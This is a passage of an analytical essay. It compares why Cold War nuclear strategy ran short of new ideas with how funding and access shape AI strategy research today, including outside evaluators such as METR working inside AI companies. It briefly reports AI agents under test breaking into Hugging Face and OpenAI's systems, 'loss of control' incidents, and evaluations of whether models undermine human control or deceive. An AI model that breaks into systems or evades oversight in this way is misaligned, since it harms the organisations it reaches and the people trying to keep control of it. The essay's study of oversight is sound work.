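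Strategists noticed the change in technology. McNamara's analysts were already worrying about Soviet missiles with several warheads in 1965, and the United States began deploying its own in 1970. The notes to *The McNamara Legacy* cite work from these years on missile guidance, a 1968 paper by Wohlstetter on new technologies, and Benjamin Lambeth's 1972 article on crises, "Deterrence in the MIRV Era". MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) are warheads that travel on one missile but can hit separate targets.

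So technology reopened a question that had seemed closed, but answering it did not require a new theory. Someone asking whether 125 surviving missiles were enough would still have used the distinction between a first and a second strike, which dated from the 1950s. They could have looked up the damage in Enthoven and Smith's table, where 100 one-megaton warheads kill 37 million people, and added the submarines and bombers that the example leaves out. The rest of the argument was still, as in 1959, about how a Soviet leader would interpret such a number.

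The strategists' answer to one of their main questions still held after multiple warheads arrived, which is decent evidence that they had answered it correctly. But the new warheads also show that there was still plenty of work to do. If new theory had depended only on having something important to analyse, their arrival should have produced some.

### The contradiction over NATO

The problem strategists could not solve concerned Europe. Betts describes it as a contradiction between two goals of Western governments. They wanted a stable nuclear balance between Washington and Moscow, which meant that starting a nuclear war had to be suicidal for either side. They also wanted to deter the Soviet army from attacking Western Europe. Most people in the West thought NATO's conventional forces were too weak to do this, so NATO relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first.

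In the example with single warheads, the Soviet Union has 500 missiles left after an American attack. No sane president would start such a war, which is good for stability but weakens the threat to start one over Germany. The more stable the United States made the balance, the less anyone should have believed that threat.

"Nuclear Weapons Debate," a 1966 survey in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, shows how the two aims led to different arsenals. If nuclear weapons only had to deter a nuclear attack on the United States, a small force aimed at cities might be enough, provided it could survive. If they also had to protect other interests, the country needed more weapons and more sophisticated ones. Betts adds that reliance on the threat of first use kept either government from accepting any hint of inferiority in nuclear forces, which made the competition harder to slow.

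By the early 1960s strategists had considered most of the obvious ways to deter a Soviet attack, and each had a serious flaw. The threat of massive retaliation was hard to believe. Forces able to destroy Soviet missiles in a first strike might have made it believable, but would also have given Moscow a reason to strike early in a crisis. NATO could have built up its conventional forces, but this was expensive, and Brodie and others doubted that it was wise.

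According to an essay in Texas National Security Review, Schelling considered a case in which Soviet bloc forces destroyed an American division on the road to Berlin. He assumed that an early threat of all-out nuclear war would be neither wise nor credible, but he found it hard to imagine the United States giving up after losing a conventional battle. Using nuclear weapons to win the battle also made little sense to him, because the fighting would then either pause or grow into general war. He concluded that the purpose of any nuclear use would be to raise the risk the enemy faced.

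Schelling's answer is the cleverest, and scholars still argue about it, but it works around the contradiction without removing it. A threat to raise the risk of a general war frightens the enemy only if the danger is real, and then the United States is in danger too. Betts says that none of the theorizing about how to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons produced a consistently rational solution.

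More research could hardly have found a way to make starting a nuclear war suicidal in every case but sensible in some, because those aims contradict each other. The United States could resolve the contradiction by giving up one of them or by defending Europe with conventional forces, which would make the nuclear threat unnecessary. That choice was mainly a matter of money and politics.

This contradiction does not easily explain the slowdown, because strategists had known about it since the 1950s and it was one of their best sources of ideas. Kaufmann's work on credibility, Osgood's on limited war, Snyder's on the difference between defence and deterrence, and Schelling's on risk all bear on it. An insoluble problem can keep a field busy for a long time. The explanation therefore works only if strategists had tried the plausible solutions by about 1962 and nobody could think of another after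 that. That is possible, but such claims always look true in hindsight.

### What each explanation predicts

Anyone can say in hindsight that a field had run out of ideas, so the claim needs to predict something that the institutional explanation does not.

| Explanation | When new concepts become rare | Strategists who kept money and access | If money and jobs return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | Soon after the main books, whatever happens to budgets | Produce less new theory, or change subject | More applications and tests of old ideas |
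| Main question unanswerable | Once people have tried the main solutions | Keep returning to the old problem, or look for ways round it | Little new theory without new methods or evidence |
| Institutional | Soon after sponsors, jobs or access change | Keep producing new theory | New concepts return too |

The timing of the slowdown does little to identify its cause. A slowdown around 1962, shortly after most of the major books appeared, would fit both kinds of exhaustion, but it would also fit the move of RAND analysts into McNamara's Pentagon in 1961.

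The other two columns are more useful because some of the best strategists kept their funding and access, and the funding later came back.

### Schelling, Kahn, Wohlstetter and Marshall after 1965

Thomas Schelling had a Harvard professorship and, until 1970, access to classified information and an audience in the government. If the institutional explanation were right, we would expect him to have written more nuclear theory between *Arms and Influence* in 1966 and his break with Washington. Instead he wrote about the value of saving lives, and then about how neighbourhoods can become almost entirely segregated even when residents object only to being heavily outnumbered.

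Schelling used the same sort of reasoning here as in his work on nuclear threats, where each side's best choice also depends on the other's. His method was evidently not exhausted, since it gave him a striking result as soon as he applied it to something else, but perhaps nuclear strategy was. The war may also have pushed him to change subject, but he had begun to do so before he stopped advising the government.

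Herman Kahn ran his own organisation, the Hudson Institute, so no dean or Air Force officer could tell him what to work on. After publishing *On Escalation* in 1965, he turned mainly to forecasting. *The Year 2000*, written with Anthony Wiener, came out in 1967, and later books dealt with Japan's rise and the prospects for economic growth. His last book on nuclear war, *Thinking About the Unthinkable in the 1980s*, appeared in 1984, a year after his death. He adapted its title from one he had used in 1962.

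Kahn's turn to forecasting fits fairly well with the idea that the theory was exhausted, but he may have made it as much for funding as out of curiosity. The Hudson Institute depended on clients, and by the late 1960s companies and civilian agencies would pay for forecasts.

Albert Wohlstetter is a better test because he never left the subject. He taught at Chicago and had the respect of both parties. According to Zarate and Sokolski, McNamara gave him the Defense Department's highest honour in 1965, Donald Rumsfeld gave it to him again in 1977, and Ronald Reagan gave him and his wife, Roberta, the Medal of Freedom in 1985. He and Roberta wrote hundreds of articles and studies. If money, access and reputation were enough to produce new nuclear theory, Wohlstetter should have produced it.

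Much of what Wohlstetter wrote on deterrence after 1965 criticized or applied existing ideas. He argued for defending American missile forces in 1969, attacked assured destruction in 1974, and discussed the ethics of bombing civilians in 1983. In the 1970s he also made an important correction to other people's claim that Soviet weapons programmes were simply a reaction to American ones. The historian Michael Howard thought this did a great deal of good, though he found Wohlstetter's pursuit of his opponents a little frightening.

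Wohlstetter still had new ideas later in his career, but few of them were about how two nuclear powers deter each other. His more original work was on the spread of nuclear weapons. In "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" (1976), he argued that the rules meant to prevent it let a country come close to a bomb through its civilian nuclear industry. He had worried about the spread of nuclear weapons since at least 1961, when he wrote about nuclear weapons for NATO allies, but the argument about civilian fuel opened up a large area of research.

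Andrew Marshall had the best access of the four. According to Schutte's *Casting Net Assessment* (2015), he advised the Central Intelligence Agency in the 1960s on matters that are still partly secret, worked briefly for Henry Kissinger on the National Security Council, and took over the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in October 1973. He was still there forty years later. His best-known later idea, the "revolution in military affairs", became prominent in the 1990s and mostly concerned how new technology and organisation would change conventional war.

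The evidence so far is consistent with the theory having run out of new ideas. But Schutte also says that Marshall had developed most of his formative ideas, including an unusual understanding of how organisations behave, before he entered the government. If some of that thinking dates from the 1960s, a strategist who stayed at RAND with time and access found a new question after new concepts had become rare in print. A list of famous books would miss this work because Marshall published little and worked largely by encouraging other people.

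In 1968 James Schlesinger, an economist at RAND, wrote that strategy "depends on the image of the foe". According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), he thought American analysts had imagined a rational enemy who shared their values, and had therefore swung between seeing the Soviets as brutes who understood only force and seeing them as urbane partners. In a series of RAND papers, he said that analysts were ignoring a country's history and how its organisations behaved.

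Wohlstetter's theory implied that a country with a small and vulnerable force should worry a great deal about a surprise attack. The Soviet Union had such a force in the early 1960s, but The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) reports that it kept its strike forces at low readiness. The article attributes this to the Kremlin's overriding concern with the survival of the regime. It also relates Soviet forces to the country's history as a land power with no comparable tradition of long-range aviation, drawing on Colin Gray's idea of "national styles". Whether or not these explanations are right, nobody could have deduced them from the assumptions of deterrence theory, and why the Soviet Union behaved this way was still an important open question in 1965.

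The test is also biased towards the conclusion that the theory had run out of new ideas. Each of the four had already done his most famous work, or had at least spent fifteen years in the field. In 1965 Wohlstetter was in his early fifties and the others were in their forties. Few people have two ideas as good as the second-strike force, so these men might have slowed down even if much theory had remained to be discovered.

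Newcomers are fairer evidence, and they did find new ideas. Jervis drew on psychology, Steinbruner on the study of organisations, and Smoke on historical cases, working with Alexander George, who had been one of RAND's early strategists. Each made progress by dropping the assumption that a government behaves like one rational person, or by checking it against evidence. This suggests that strategists had used up what they could deduce from the old assumptions, but not that the subject had nothing left to offer.

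### The revival as a test

From the late 1970s, nearly everything that had been missing, according to the institutional explanation, came back. Ford's centres were training people, the new journals gave them somewhere to publish, and the Cold War had revived. By the mid-1970s the Congressional Budget Office and the Office of Technology Assessment were publishing authoritative defence data. Walt reports that the security section of the International Studies Association, the main society for scholars of international relations, grew from 316 members in 1980 to 683 in 1990. The association as a whole grew about half as fast.

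If a shortage of these things had been the only reason new concepts stopped appearing, they should have returned. Betts says that scholars instead mostly produced variations on old themes, and that the most novel work was empirical. In that work, scholars found out what the war plans contained, whether orders would get through, and why intelligence services had missed past attacks.

Betts says that the nuclear impasse alone drove scholars to study conventional forces. Since nobody had found a rational way to threaten nuclear war over Europe, analysts asked whether NATO needed the threat as much as people supposed. They took up the question where McNamara's staff had left it in the mid-1960s, and examined in more depth the data and assumptions behind the official estimates of the balance in Europe. They also borrowed concepts from nuclear theory, asking whether armies and their plans of attack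 tempted either side to strike first, as nuclear strategists asked about missile forces.

This is roughly what one would expect if the main question had no answer. Scholars did not solve the problem of the nuclear threat, and the best of them worked on making it matter less.

Baldwin also thinks that the new "international security studies" of the 1980s looked much like the field as it had been since 1955. He quotes a specialist who had surveyed the subject in 1975 and who saw no marked change in the problems people were working on. But he attributes the decline after 1965 to the reduced importance of the Cold War, to Vietnam, and to the narrowing of the field that he dates from the mid-1950s, and does not conclude that the ideas had run out.

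If Baldwin is right, the strategists of the golden age had exhausted a question that was too narrow. He says that scholars before 1955 were often aware of the security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself alarm its neighbours and leave everyone less safe. This made them cautious about military policy. Jervis returned to the dilemma in 1978 and asked when it would be severe and when mild, in one of the most important articles of the revival. Walt similarly says that the early deterrence theorists took a hostile aggressor for granted and did not ask why an opponent would want to challenge the existing order. Warnings that threats could provoke more threats came mainly from peace researchers, who were outside the field. Strategists could have asked these questions in 1965, but they mostly did not.

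The revival is also a somewhat unfair test of whether the theory had run out of ideas. Once someone had pointed out that a retaliatory force must survive an attack, everyone who wrote about survival afterward was elaborating. Scholars in 1980 could not invent deterrence again, however talented and well paid they were. Command-and-control research cast doubt on much of the logic of nuclear stability, which is a fundamental result, but it is easy to classify as new evidence about an old theory. If that research counts as basic, the revival looks less like elaboration, and the case that the theory was exhausted is weaker.

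Money does not seem to have started the revival. Walt thinks it came mainly from new policy problems and unsolved puzzles, and that the largest grants only sustained it.

### How the causes could have worked together

The exhaustion of ideas and the field's institutional problems could also have made each other worse. Most simply, a shortage of good problems could have driven able people out. An economist who can choose between a tenth refinement of the survival calculation and a first model of segregation will probably choose segregation. Schelling's career fits this pattern, and perhaps Kahn's does too. Each departure would then have left fewer people to notice new questions or to train students who might.

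A shortage of new ideas cannot explain everyone who left. Hitch, Rowen and Enthoven moved to Washington in the early 1960s, when the field was at its most inventive, because McNamara offered them the power to put their ideas into practice. Their departures may have caused some of the apparent exhaustion.

The other possibility is that institutions removed the people who would have found the next questions. The early theory had drawn on different kinds of work. Walt points out that the idea of manipulating risk came from game theory, while the theory of stability came from the bases study. By the late 1960s few economists still worked on strategy, and the empirical studies had moved into the Pentagon. Schlesinger, who had seen the problems with assuming a rational enemy, left RAND for the Nixon administration in 1969 and became secretary of defense four years later. He presumably had less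 time there to write about Soviet history, though he had more influence over nuclear policy than any theorist.

Game theory is a more specific example of what the field may have lost. In Schelling's day it had no good way to describe a crisis in which neither side knows how much the other cares, as is normally the case. John Harsanyi, an economist at Berkeley, published a general method for describing such situations in 1967 and 1968. At about the same time, the federal Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was paying a group of mathematicians and economists to study negotiations in which one side knows something the other does not. Harsanyi was in the group, as was Robert Aumann, who later shared the Nobel prize with Schelling.

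The kind of analytical tool that Walt thinks the theory needed appeared just as the field began producing fewer new ideas, and some of the people developing it were working on arms control. Strategists made little use of it for well over a decade. In the 1980s, Robert Powell and others applied newer game theory to nuclear crises, which Walt says let them relax some of the original model's assumptions. Someone might have done this earlier if economics departments had wanted nuclear strategists in 1970. It is harder to say how much difference that would have made, because the newer methods need restrictive assumptions of their own, and an earlier start might only have produced a more precise version of what Schelling had already said.

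## Funding and access in AI strategy compared with nuclear strategy

AI strategy is research on how governments, companies and others should act as AI systems become more capable. As with nuclear strategy in the 1950s, a few organisations control the technology, and people who write about it from outside depend on others for money and information. If a change in sponsors or access slowed nuclear theory, similar changes might slow AI strategy too, and observers can watch for them as they happen.

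People usually compare AI and nuclear weapons as technologies. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point reports that experts and officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. Prasad and Schneider come closer to comparing the research, though they do not discuss AI strategy. They think RAND's success has lessons for modern research organisations about talent, culture and intellectual freedom, but that nobody can recreate the conditions behind it. Splice Today's *Where's Today's Dr. Strangelove?* (2026) compares the strategists' golden age with the present and judges the strategists "better than nothing". Any closer parallel between how nuclear strategy and AI strategy get money and information is therefore an inference, and some of the parallels are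 weak.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded work on AI risk since 2015. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than its largest partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures therefore probably supplied about four-fifths of the total, a larger share than the Air Force provided of RAND's outside funding by 1959.

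Most of the AI money that Berger itemises is for technical safety, or research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Coefficient Giving's funding for this rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total was spread over more than 200 grants, so the average was under $800,000. Strategy falls under a separate governance programme, whose *Request for Proposals* invited projects in policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis, and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Wohlstetter's team needed three years for the bases study, so a similar project today would probably have to win a renewal before it finished.

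These sums are not enough to calculate what share of all AI strategy research Coefficient funds, so they do not allow a proper comparison with the Air Force. They do suggest that a decision by one family foundation could affect a large part of the field.

Coefficient is also changing how it chooses projects. Berger recalls that it gave grantees a lot of flexibility in the early years, when talent and strategic clarity were scarce. Its open call on governance closed in January 2026. According to an announcement reproduced by Granted AI, a grants database, Coefficient expected its governance giving to grow but would put more staff time into finding and filling gaps it considers critical. Berger warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who fit into the funder's own vision. RAND's strategists did their best work under a contract that named no particular studies, so closer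 direction by Coefficient could limit new ideas, although a funder that looks for gaps may also pay for questions nobody had proposed.

RAND now works on AI strategy. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) surveys existing AI strategy documents and sets out six archetypal strategies that the United States could follow. According to Prasad and Schneider, RAND's revenue was over $350 million in 2022, much of it from the military. That figure covers every subject RAND studies, so it doesn't show how much RAND spends on AI.

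AI companies have also started paying for outside scrutiny. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Each would average at least $200 million a year, more than Coefficient gave to technical safety in 2025, though a company may count things as safety work that a foundation would not. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should examine a company from the inside while doing other significant business with it.

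METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, wondered in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who would support such groups in the long run.

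The Air Force funded RAND, held the secrets RAND needed, and was often the target of its criticism. In AI these roles are more separate, because philanthropists fund much of the outside research while the companies hold the information. A strategist who annoys a company can therefore lose access without losing a salary. This is better than depending on one sponsor for both money and information, but the companies still have a lot of power over any work that needs their data.

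### Researchers inside the companies

AI companies can offer strategists influence, as McNamara's Pentagon did, and much more money. Berger says some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at a big AI company and think safety work there would do about as much good as making grants. Graduates of MATS, a training programme that Coefficient has supported since 2019, make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies and at government institutes.

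Coefficient also lost several of its longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy in 2025, including Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Berger was sad to lose them but took it as a good sign that research groups such as METR and Forethought could now do this kind of work. Cotra's later work supports his view. By August 2026 she was at METR, examining records inside OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for a report that METR then published. Enthoven, by contrast, mostly stopped writing for the public when he got closer to secret information in 1961.

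Researchers employed by the companies have less freedom. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted to publish more freely. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. According to CNBC, a spokesperson said they had broken rules on handling sensitive company information, while two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account.

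Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. But Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If so, the firings could make staff more cautious, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

Researchers who leave AI companies can still influence the debate. CNBC reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his September 2026 essay calling for slower development after researchers had left his company and publicly warned about the dangers. Such warnings hardly count as new strategic ideas, however, and what the remaining researchers work on matters more. McNamara's analysts mostly studied whatever the next budget required, and company researchers may likewise spend most of their time on whether a particular model is safe to use or sell. This is an inference from how the jobs are set up, and company researchers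 do publish a good deal.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders cannot use a company's newest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

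A strategist estimating how long governments have to prepare would want this sort of evidence, and could not have gathered it from public models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge how fast research is moving because most of it happens inside the leading companies.

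METR also relayed a figure that is weaker evidence than the trend in benchmark scores. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had criticised a similar Anthropic survey six months earlier, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

Readers cannot check either figure properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers of Wohlstetter's 1959 article in *Foreign Affairs* had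 much the same difficulty checking its claims.

Most records of AI incidents are also private. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents at the company that showed a "loss of control". According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of cases at the major companies. It wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the investigations. Without the records, strategists cannot tell how many of the incidents were serious.

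### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

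OpenAI chose the dates the team could examine. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's systems, and the company's own investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR took no money but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

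The team still had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and more than 70,000 of the messages and files the agents had sent each other. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, and on the last visit it supplied a fuller set of transcripts because METR had pointed out gaps. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

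METR explains in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says these considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. Few researchers are so open about this kind of pressure. The footnote shows that an evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because a company can decline to invite it again.

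As with Pearl Harbor, the need to explain a disaster seems to have opened the records. If so, access could shrink again once the public loses interest.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

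Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access about a month later, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

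So far only METR has this level of access. Other evaluators get less, and some, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. METR's heavily redacted November report is a poor test of the new terms because, according to McCandlish, the work began earlier and was separate from the pledge. Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public.

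OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It divided the work among four organisations.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Six people with access close to an employee's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
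| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its priorities within an agreed scope |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics quickly pointed out that this was much narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive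 conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the July attack, so he knows the subject well, but he also has a grievance.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

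Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and thought the evaluators credible, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain its working conditions and limits an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work for OpenAI.

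By late November 2026, Anthropic had begun to do what it promised, though only with METR, and OpenAI had begun something smaller. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But banks cannot ask their regulators to leave, while the accord does not require Anthropic and OpenAI to keep inviting their evaluators. AI companies have their own risk teams, so they probably need METR less than the Air Force needed RAND in 1962.

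### Where the parallel fails

American nuclear strategists could get secret data on American forces only from their own government, whereas AI evaluators can deal with several companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them. When a company offers poor terms, critics can also compare them with its rivals' terms. OpenAI's critics could point to the better terms Anthropic had announced a month before.

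Outsiders can also learn much more by themselves than they could in nuclear strategy. Nobody at Columbia could test a missile, but anyone can use a released AI model and study how it behaves. Some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, are open-weight, which means that people can download them and run or modify them on their own computers. AI strategists therefore have a steady supply of evidence that could show their assumptions to be wrong, which nuclear strategists never had. However, public models probably lag behind the ones inside the companies, and researchers can learn little from them about how a company uses its own systems.

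Outside evaluators also criticise the companies openly, whereas RAND gave the Air Force its unwelcome advice in confidence. In May 2026 METR (2026) said publicly that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access between the two reviews, so it evidently did not cut METR off for the criticism in May.

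The field, or at least its technical side, is also growing. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the programme now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from a film, *The AI Doc*, that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety. That seems inconsistent with MATS's report that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time on AI safety and security, because two years of cohorts that size would exceed 200 people. Berger also writes that by early 2025 technical safety research was short of money and talent rather than useful lines of research, the opposite of what one would expect in an exhausted field.

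But growth in funding is weaker evidence of new ideas in strategy than it seems. Much of the Ford Foundation's money for international studies in 1964 went to other subjects, and Coefficient's technical budget could likewise more than triple while few people worked on strategy. The number of new strategic concepts that later researchers use would be a better measure, but AI strategy is too young a field to count these reliably.

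### How to recognise an institutional slowdown

If AI strategy slowed because companies restricted access, work that needs inside information should slow first. New ideas about how quickly AI might speed up its own development, or how to keep control of agents inside a company, would become rare. Work that outsiders can do with public models, or by reasoning about governments and treaties, would continue much as before. A slowdown in both kinds of work at once would point to money, fashion or a shortage of ideas as the cause.

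METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which allows an unusually direct test of how much access matters. It will work under broad terms at Anthropic and narrower terms at OpenAI. If METR regularly raises questions in its reports on Anthropic that it could not have asked at OpenAI, access matters a great deal. The test is imperfect because the companies have different problems and METR has a different task at each.

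If people who leave AI companies soon publish new ideas they developed there, the companies were probably holding those ideas back. If they mostly repeat older arguments more boldly, as Kaufmann did after he left the Pentagon for Brookings, the companies had restricted what they said but may not have suppressed much new thinking.

Outsiders can also track changes in the restrictions. METR states in its reports whether a company removed important evidence, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim. Nuclear strategists outside the government had no comparable disclosures. If redactions and refusals increased and fewer new ideas followed, that would support the institutional explanation, although companies might also redact more because their models had become more dangerous.

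A cut in philanthropic money would be easier to interpret. If Coefficient reduced its governance grants and its grantees stopped producing new ideas while researchers at universities, RAND and the companies continued to, the cut would be the likely cause. If well-funded strategists with good access began moving to other subjects, as Schelling did in the late 1960s, the problem would more likely be a shortage of good questions.
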